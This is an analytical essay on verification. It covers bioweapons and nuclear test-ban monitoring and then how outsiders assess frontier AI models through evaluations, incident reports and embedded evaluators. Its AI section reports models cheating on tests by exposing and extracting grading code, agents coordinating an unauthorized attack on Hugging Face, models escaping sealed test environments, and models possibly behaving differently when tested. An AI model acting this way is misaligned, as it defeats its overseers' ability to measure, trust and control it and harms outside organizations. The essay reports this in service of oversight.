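In 1994 the members set up a group that went on to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and by 2001 its draft provided for compulsory declarations, visits to sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the measures would not detect a determined violator but would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. In December it proposed ending the group's mandate, and the members had to suspend their review conference for almost a year. Other governments also disputed parts of the text, so the protocol might not have passed even with American support.

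Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the members created a Working Group on strengthening the convention. They urged it to finish before the end of 2025, but its December session closed without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States*, 2025). By the end of the ninth session, in August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft text, formally or informally. But CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that agreement on each paragraph is provisional until the members accept the whole report by consensus. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned the phrase "legally binding".

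The group's last five working days are due on 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about an agreement but warned that failure could make the whole process implode. The draft would create one body to review scientific developments, another to promote international cooperation, and a further working group to continue discussing compliance and verification, but it would not provide for inspectors. In December 2025 delegates noted that the draft gave the support unit more tasks without more money.

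Meanwhile, the United States had announced a more ambitious idea. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to use the political opening rather than analyse the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* points out that neither the White House nor the State Department released a plan with the speech. CBW Events' daily accounts of the Working Group eleven months later describe American interventions on legal wording and funding but no proposal for an AI system.

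The Georgetown Security Studies Review outlines how such a system could work without site visits. Software would read the returns in their different languages, compare them with public and commercial data, and flag omissions for somebody to follow up. This would help with the shortage of people to read the returns and make a careless lie riskier. It would be much less effective against a government that kept its programme out of both public records and its return, as the Soviet Union tried to do.

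The support unit could not run such a system under its present mandate, and Iran's objection to open sources suggests that changing the mandate by consensus would be hard. Any member government could start comparing the returns with other data now, because every member can read even the restricted ones. If the United States did so, however, a government it accused could dismiss the results as an American accusation rather than an international finding.

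## What can be concluded from outside: the nuclear test ban's monitoring system

Governments can also gather evidence that doesn't rely on a suspected state's own reports, such as tremors, traces of gas in the air or satellite images. How much this evidence proves depends on how often it would appear if the state were innocent.

### From a suspicious sign to a probability

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a state is breaking a ban at 20 per cent. A satellite then photographs a new tunnel at an old test site. Such tunnels appear in 60 per cent of cases where a state is breaking the ban and in 10 per cent of cases where it is not.

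In a hypothetical group of 100 states in this position, 20 are cheating. Twelve of those 20 have a tunnel, as do eight of the 80 innocent states. Of the 20 states with a tunnel, 12 are cheating, so a tunnel raises the chance of a violation from 20 to 60 per cent. Of the 80 without one, eight are cheating, so the absence of a tunnel lowers the chance to 10 per cent.

Statisticians call this Bayes' rule and often write it in odds:

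odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the sign if guilty ÷ chance of the sign if innocent)

Here the odds before are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the ratio in brackets is 6. Multiplying them gives odds of 1.5, or a 60 per cent chance. If innocent states dug such tunnels as often as guilty ones, the ratio would be 1 and the chance would stay at 20 per cent, however suspicious the tunnel looked. A second sign of the same strength would raise the chance to 90 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first, which it would not be if two laboratories had studied the same seismometer recording.

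Outside evidence can therefore show quite firmly that an event happened or that a capability exists. A large underground explosion shakes the ground in a way that earthquakes seldom do, and a successful missile flight shows that a state can build the missile. Outside evidence seldom shows that a state is hiding nothing, because the absence of a sign is strong evidence only if violations almost always produce that sign. If tunnels appeared in 95 per cent of violations, finding none would cut the chance of a violation to just over 1 per cent, but if they appeared in only 10 per cent, finding none would leave the chance unchanged. A peaceful purpose is also hard to establish from a distance, because civilian and military projects look alike when distinguishability is low, and the ratio is then close to 1.

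### A worldwide network without inspectors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. It will enter into force 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 (AP, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, 2026). Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organization in Vienna, told the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* that Tonga, which is not one of the nine, had become the 188th signatory in July 2026 (Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*).

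The organization is formally a preparatory commission but is commonly called CTBTO, the abbreviation of its intended successor. It already runs most of the treaty's sensors but cannot send inspectors until the treaty enters into force. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 325 fixed-term staff, about two-thirds of them in verification work, and a 2026 budget of about $139 million, the same as in 2025.

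| Stations | What they pick up | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves in the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |

Sixteen laboratories will support these stations, for a total of 337 facilities in 89 countries. The host countries operate the stations and send the recordings to Vienna, so a host can stop sending them. In August 2019 an accident at a Russian missile range released radiation and killed at least five people, and several Russian radionuclide stations then stopped sending data. Russia said sending the data was voluntary. Stations in other countries can partly fill such a gap, and an outage just after an accident is itself suspicious. Russia has nevertheless stayed in the system,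 and it completed the last of its 32 facilities in December 2023, shortly after it revoked its ratification of the treaty.

The lack of a treaty in force also causes funding problems. Much of the equipment is old. *Governing the Atom Brief 7* (2024), from the VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, reports that some signatories consider the network only provisionally deployed until the treaty enters into force. At the end of 2025, members had paid 84 per cent of the dollar part of that year's dues, down from 95 per cent a year earlier.

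### How a tremor becomes an entry in a bulletin

Seismometers continuously record ground movement. Software at the organization's data centre in Vienna detects when the movement rises above the background, then searches for waves recorded at different stations that could have come from one source. Because the waves travel at known speeds, the differences in their arrival times show where and when the event took place.

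The software produces its first list of events about an hour after the recordings arrive. It then requests recordings from the auxiliary seismic stations and adds infrasound to make a second list within four hours. A third, which includes late arrivals, follows within six, according to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*. The process is automatic up to this point. Analysts then review and correct the third list and search for events the software missed. *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (2023) found that they add about 20 per cent of the events in their version by hand. After further review and quality checks, the data centre issues the result as its Reviewed Event Bulletin.

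In 2025 the members' technical working group approved a new program, NET-VISA, to produce the list that analysts start from. It applies Bayes' rule to the whole network. It calculates how probable a pattern of signals would be if an event had occurred at a particular place, and combines that with how often events occur there.

A separate program marks events that are clearly natural, for example because they happened deeper than anyone could drill. According to Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, who work at the data centre, it can rule out 32 per cent of events this way. Another 35 per cent are below magnitude 3.5, too small for the program to consider, and 19 per cent have too little data. The remaining 14 per cent are not ruled out, but most of them are probably ordinary earthquakes or mine blasts, since the program only removes events and never identifies a nuclear test.

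The staff do not decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The data centre sends its bulletins and the raw recordings to the signatories "for their assessment", and the treaty's protocol leaves final judgements on the nature of any event to them. Calling an event a nuclear test would amount to accusing a member of breaking the treaty, and governments were unwilling to give that power to officials who depend on all of them for money and stations. Governments may also hold intelligence that the staff have never seen. However, many lack the seismologists to reach a judgement of their own. Since 2022 the organization has run a programme to equip them, and 17 countries have set up or revived a national data centre.

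### What the sensors recorded of North Korea's tests

North Korea is the only country known to have tested nuclear weapons since 1998. The network recorded all six tests, from a tremor of about magnitude 4 in October 2006 to one of about magnitude 6 in September 2017. Twenty-two seismic stations detected the first test, although the network was far from complete.

The seismic signals showed that explosions had occurred and roughly how large they were, but a big enough charge of ordinary explosives shakes the ground in much the same way. Radioactive xenon is better evidence of a nuclear blast. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon that matched a release from North Korea. A Japanese station detected xenon 55 days after the 2013 test. No station found any from the 2009 explosion, though it was larger than the first, presumably because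 the rock had sealed the gas in. Outsiders still had little doubt that the 2009 test was nuclear, since North Korea announced it and would have needed thousands of tonnes of conventional explosive to fake it.

Floyd (2026), in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, points out that the network detected every declared North Korean test, including the smallest. This is good evidence that the network works for explosions of that size, but it doesn't show how many undeclared tests the network missed. In 2012 the Swedish physicist Lars-Erik De Geer argued from traces of radioactivity in the region that North Korea had also conducted a very small test in spring 2010. Seismologists have since disagreed about whether there was a matching explosion.

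Floyd also told reporters that any state developing a nuclear weapon would need to test it, and that everybody would then know. It is reasonable to expect that a test above the network's detection limit would be noticed, but a state does not always need to test. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, and South Africa built six weapons without any confirmed test. If the network detects no nuclear explosion, that is evidence that nobody has set off a large one, but much weaker evidence that nobody has a bomb.

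### Two small tremors near Lop Nur

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site in the north-western desert. China called the charge groundless. The CTBTO first said it had recorded nothing that day consistent with a nuclear test explosion. The United States then released some details, including a magnitude of 2.75, and on 17 February CTBTO (2026) reported that its network had detected two very small events near the site, 12 seconds apart.

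The two statements are compatible, but a reader needs to know the network's limit to see why. It can identify an explosion anywhere in the world if it is equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. The events of June 2020 were far below that size, and well below the minimum magnitude for the organization's screening program. The organization said it could not assess their cause with confidence from its data alone.

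American officials were much more certain. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, saw "very little possibility" of anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). His evidence included a recording from a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away. An explosion pushes rock outwards, producing strong compressional waves, while an earthquake slides rock sideways, producing stronger shear waves. Ben Dando of NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that watches for nuclear tests, agreed that the Kazakh recording looked more like an explosion. But the signal was weak, only one station had a good recording, and small earthquakes can produce the same pattern. NORSAR would neither confirm nor refute the claim.

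Under Bayes' rule, two people can interpret the same recording correctly and still disagree about its cause, because they started with different estimates. Suppose an explosion is three times as likely as an earthquake to produce this pattern. An official who already thought the chance of an explosion was 50 per cent would raise it to 75, while a seismologist who started at 5 per cent would reach only 14. The official may have good secret reasons for starting at 50, but outsiders cannot check them. Even a confirmed explosion could have been a conventional one, which the treaty permits.

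The United States also alleged that China had muffled its tests by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 study by the American National Academies, which found that a cavity in salt had once reduced the apparent size of a test by a factor of 70. The study's estimate for hard rock, like that at Lop Nur, was a factor of 20 to 40. A decoupled 300-tonne explosion there would look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes.

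That may still be large enough to detect. The 500-tonne limit applies worldwide, but seismologists can detect much smaller explosions at a site where they can compare a new signal with recordings of earlier tests. Liang quotes an estimate of a few tonnes or less for such sites. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, uses this kind of comparison to search that day's recordings again for events that the bulletin left out. Satellite pictures have helped less. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the American research institute CSIS, found nothing in them that supported or disproved the accusation.

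Better instruments have already lowered the detection limit below the 1,000 tonnes for which governments designed the network, and they will lower it further. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reported that the United States set off a conventional explosion underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its own detection of small tests. But Floyd accepts that the network will never detect explosions with yields close to zero, which the treaty also bans. The treaty relies on consultation between governments to address these and, if that fails, on inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of a future executive council would have to vote for an inspection under this "green light" procedure. The organization chose Namibia for a full rehearsal in 2026 with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, some playing the inspectors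 and others the inspected state.

### Three inspections a year or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were already arguing about small underground tests in the early 1960s, when they were negotiating a complete ban. They could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space without entering each other's territory. Underground explosions were harder because seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of tremors they could not identify. By early 1963 the United States had reduced its demand from about 20 inspections a year to seven. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three. He believed an American negotiator had told a Soviet colleague that two to four would be enough, but the American denied it.

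Suppose the Soviet Union had 70 unexplained tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Seven visits would give a 10 per cent chance of reaching the test, and three visits about 4 per cent. If five of the tremors were tests, the chance of reaching at least one would be 42 per cent with seven visits and 20 per cent with three. Real inspectors would choose better than at random, but seismologists could not say what chance would be high enough to deter Khrushchev or satisfy the US Senate.

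The governments also disagreed about how inspectors would work, so a compromise at five might not have produced a treaty. In August 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and continued testing underground.

Daley explains that Nancy Gallagher's argument that politicians decide how much verification is "adequate" also applies to decoupling. The technique was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in a given kind of rock or whether the excavation would reveal it. Opponents of a ban assumed that it would work well and treated any remaining chance of evasion as reason enough to reject one. Supporters stressed how difficult evasion would be and what a cheat would risk. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not settle which standard to use.

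The treaty's later history largely supports Gallagher. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents feared that small tests would escape detection. The network has improved a great deal since then, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty. But some senators also believed that American weapons would need testing to remain reliable, and better sensors could not have answered that objection. Technology did limit politicians' choice in 1963, when they banned tests only where they could detect explosions from outside.

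### Twenty years of rehearsal

While governments were failing to agree on a complete test ban, their seismologists worked out how to monitor one. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, which lasted for twenty years. The group was instructed to design an international exchange of seismic data, but not to judge whether the exchange would be adequate to verify a ban, so members could cooperate without conceding anything in the political argument.

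The group held three large trials. In 1984 the participating countries mainly exchanged measurements, such as arrival times, that their own experts had taken from the recordings. In 1991 they also exchanged the recordings. This made a considerable difference, because a country that receives only measurements has to trust whoever took them. The third trial began in January 1995 with a prototype data centre near Washington, which became the model for the one in Vienna.

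Negotiations on the treaty opened in 1994 and took less than three years. Daley sees the group as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement, but as an imperfect model because its work took two decades and it could rely on an existing disarmament conference. The trials gave diplomats a tested design that Soviet and American experts had both worked on. They probably did not cause the treaty, since the talks began only after the Cold War had ended and Moscow and Washington had stopped testing.

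### Intelligence that members hand over

One member may give an international body far better information than the body can collect itself. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, argues that the Lop Nur dispute will be hard to settle without the full American intelligence reports or an inspection. It describes as somewhat reassuring the fact that members of Congress with access to the reports have not challenged them. Their silence is weak evidence, because they may not discuss most of what they read.

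*The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, explains why governments hold such material back. A state that exposes a violation may also expose the satellite, informant or intercepted telephone line that revealed it, and lose that source. An international body that can keep secrets can ease the problem by receiving the intelligence in confidence, checking it and announcing a conclusion without disclosing all the evidence.

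Carnegie and Carson tested this on the IAEA, which improved its protection of members' intelligence in the 1990s. They found that states then shared more intelligence with it and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing follows closely from their theory. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to better protection, because the IAEA also gained stronger inspection powers in those years and the end of the Cold War changed several countries' reasons for wanting a bomb. They also acknowledge that the states with the best intelligence gain quiet influence over what the body investigates.

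The IAEA's dealings with North Korea show how the arrangement can work. Samples its inspectors took in 1992 suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The United States then supplied satellite pictures of two apparent waste sites that North Korea had tried to disguise, and let the agency show the pictures to its governing board in February 1993. The samples and the pictures independently supported the same conclusion, and the board backed a demand to visit the sites. North Korea refused, and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

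Ten years later, the United States gave the agency documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency established that they were forged, partly by checking names and dates against public information, and told the Security Council in March 2003. The war began less than two weeks later. The agency could detect the forgery because the United States had shared the documents confidentially, but it could not make the US government change its mind.

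Genuine intelligence can also mislead if a member shares only part of it. Suppose a member has ten independent satellite pictures of a site, each with a 60 per cent chance of looking suspicious if there is a violation and a 10 per cent chance if there is not. The member shares one suspicious picture and withholds the rest. If the analyst who starts at 20 per cent treats it as the only picture, the estimated chance of a violation rises to 60 per cent. But even without a violation, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten pictures looks suspicious, so the estimate should rise only to about 28 per cent.

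A body can protect itself by asking for the whole series of pictures, buying its own, or asking other members what they have. UN sanctions investigators, who also rely on members' tips, need the same precautions. The test-ban organization is in a stronger position because every signatory can receive the same recordings from its network. When the United States made its claim about Lop Nur, seismologists in Norway could study the signal themselves and explain why it was not conclusive.

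## What can be established about AI capabilities without a right of access

Most evidence about AI capabilities exists because a company released a model, wrote about it or gave outsiders access. A seismic station in Kazakhstan can detect a tremor in China without Chinese permission, but outsiders have no comparable way to measure a model that runs only on its developer's own computers.

### Where the evidence comes from, and who can cut it off

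Developers publish research papers and, with many new models, a system card that describes how they tested the model and what safeguards it has. These documents cover experiments that nobody outside the company could repeat, but they also leave out a good deal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company, which makes the Claude models, cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A company cannot withdraw a system card that others have copied, but it can disclose less in the next one if its national law allows.

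Anyone with an account can test a released model, and others can repeat the test, so this evidence is the easiest to check. It covers only the public version, which may refuse a dangerous task that it could do. OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently one without the usual safeguards, when METR (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the model. A developer can alter or retire a released model, or close a tester's account. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then keep a copy.

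Outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer can refuse the next request. Such tests also tend to come late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. The paper's main example is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper argues that a check of the final version before release could not have caught this.

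Incident reports describe what models did to real organizations instead of simulated ones. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that Claude models had got out of test environments that should have been sealed and into other organizations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Such a report is good evidence of what a model can do, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing incident. A lack of reports is only weak evidence that models are safe, because a company may not notice an incident or may choose not to disclose it. Companies don't fully control this evidence, since victims can go public and courts can demand records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", a claim OpenAI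 can contest in court.

Data centres are the one kind of evidence that an outsider can collect without the developer's help. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and electricity records may indicate how much power a site uses. An analyst can turn power into a rough estimate of the computing available for training a model:

operations = (site power ÷ power per chip) × share of chips used × operations per second × seconds

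Suppose a site draws 140 megawatts, and each chip takes 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling and networking. The site then holds about 100,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a 90-day training run on all of them uses about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. But the chips may be a newer type that does twice as much work for the same power, and the run may have used only a quarter of them, so the total could be anywhere from 0.8 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶.

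Assessors could infer little about what a model can do even from an exact figure for computing power. Daley notes that the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. More efficient algorithms can produce more capable models with the same computing power, and some models gain new abilities by computing for longer on each question, without another training run. A government can't easily stop others from photographing a data centre from orbit, but it can stop publishing electricity figures, and satellite companies can refuse to sell the images.

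### What success proves and failure does not

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and its result is a lower bound on the model's ability. If the model completes a task, it can do so under the conditions of the test. It may fail a task it is capable of because the testers worded the instructions badly, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

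The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network on which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten runs. It averaged 22 steps per run. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

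AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm, so the result does not show that it could attack a well-defended company. The test may also have understated the model's ability, because AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and performance was still improving near that limit. An attacker who could pay for more tokens might have got further.

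Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents a site with industrial control equipment. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and never reached the industrial equipment. A run of failures can also be bad luck, since a model that succeeds one time in five will fail ten runs in a row about 11 per cent of the time.

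A month later AISI had tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the 32-step network in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network in three of ten. The April version may have been unable to finish Cooling Tower, but the newer version's results showed within weeks that this was not a limit of the technology. AISI points out that a jump like this does not always require a new model release, so a body that tracks only releases could miss it.

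Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three completions in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true completion rate of 45 per cent on the 32-step network, their totals after ten runs each would still differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The rise from three completions to six is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself, and the first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence. But a single completed run is enough to show that a model can carry out such an attack.

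Developers sometimes claim that their own tests show the most a model can do. OpenAI wrote that it had measured the capabilities of its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". More reasoning effort does bring the score closer to the model's real limit, but better tools might raise it further. OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere that results also depend on the "harness", the software that connects a model to its tools and helps it keep track of a long task. A true upper bound would have to cover every harness that somebody might build later.

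### Handicapping models to measure a trend

AISI also tests models on a large set of shorter hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It accepts that this understates what the newest models can do, but the limit lets it compare models from different years under the same conditions. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the tasks no longer distinguish between them.

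A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. At 80 per cent reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second, so the choice of estimate matters a great deal to a government planning ahead.

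The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out, and AISI calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the trend predicted, but the test had too few long tasks to measure by how much. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of all its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

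Evidence like this supports the claim that AI abilities on such tasks have grown quickly. AISI does not present its curve as a forecast and leaves open whether the two newest models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

### Eleven hours or more than 270

METR's time horizon for a model is the length of software task the model can complete with 50 per cent reliability. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark the work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

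| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds 30 per cent of the time, so its horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is above 16 hours. If the testers drop the four cheating attempts, the model has solved three of six tasks, which puts the horizon at exactly 16 hours but on a smaller sample. When METR dropped such attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

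Each rule has a reasonable use. A company that wants to know how much honest work the model can do should count cheating as failure. A security official may care more that the model found a way to cheat, since finding a flaw in a marking system also takes skill. The rule also changes how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that on METR's usual rule the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An international body that printed "11.3 hours" without the rule would have given readers a precise-looking number, though METR did not consider that figure or the other two robust.

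METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so part of the evidence for this outside assessment came from the company being assessed.

The cheating gave METR some reassurance, because the model misbehaved openly and OpenAI's monitoring caught it, which suggested that the company would also catch something worse. A later model that misbehaved less would be harder to judge, because it might have either improved or learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders could tell which had happened only with deep access to a company's internal systems.

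### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI gave three outside researchers access of this kind after the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated for several days on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Tests of a released model could not have revealed this, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records of what the agents had written.

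The researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, had little time. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises and then invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, later wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A finding that quotes the attackers' messages is still fairly reliable, since a person can check the quotation, but a finding that something did not happen is less so, because an agent may have overlooked it.

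OpenAI could also remove information before publication. The researchers state that they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust the researchers on this, but that is better than having to trust the company. According to The Decoder, METR believes that a full investigation, including into which parts of the training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

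METR had accepted tighter terms for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about the test, as they had for its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

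### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that they might have little effect if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

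Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun carrying out its promise with METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged papers or the design of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what was removed. In November METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up development of new models. Outsiders had previously relied mostly on the company's own figures for this.

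Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture is also an evaluator, although Anthropic pays for its work and the two companies run a joint business group under a December 2025 agreement. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

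OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors' terms fall well short of what Altman promised.

- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides on each request for more, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
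- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the company's controls. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within the access that OpenAI has agreed to.
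- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors did win the right to describe these limits. Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI declined, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work essential. Readers who know what the assessors were denied can at least tell which conclusions are weak. Transluce is also taking no payment and will give its complete findings to an oversight committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation.

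Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the terms plausibly fulfil the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. The pledge's wording supports him, since employees do not normally need permission to speak to most of their colleagues.

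Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, assessors would lose the kind of tip that has exposed hidden weapons programmes.

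These arrangements resemble managed access in arms control, but an inspected state has accepted a duty to admit inspectors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and could end the arrangements. An international body would receive the findings second-hand and redacted, and most of them would concern two American companies.

### Which claims a body could make

A body without inspectors, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, can say what the published research supports and where experts disagree. It can also say that a specific model completed a specific task, if it reports the number of runs, the tools, the token budget and the scoring rule. It doesn't need its own laboratory for this, because it can rely on institutes such as AISI that publish those details.

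Comparing countries is harder. The body can run the same tests on models released in each country, but it cannot see how far unreleased models have advanced, so a country whose companies delay release out of secrecy or caution would look less capable than it is. Suppose two countries have equally capable companies, but those in the first release each model at once and those in the second wait six months. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, the second country's public models would have time horizons less than half as long as the first's.

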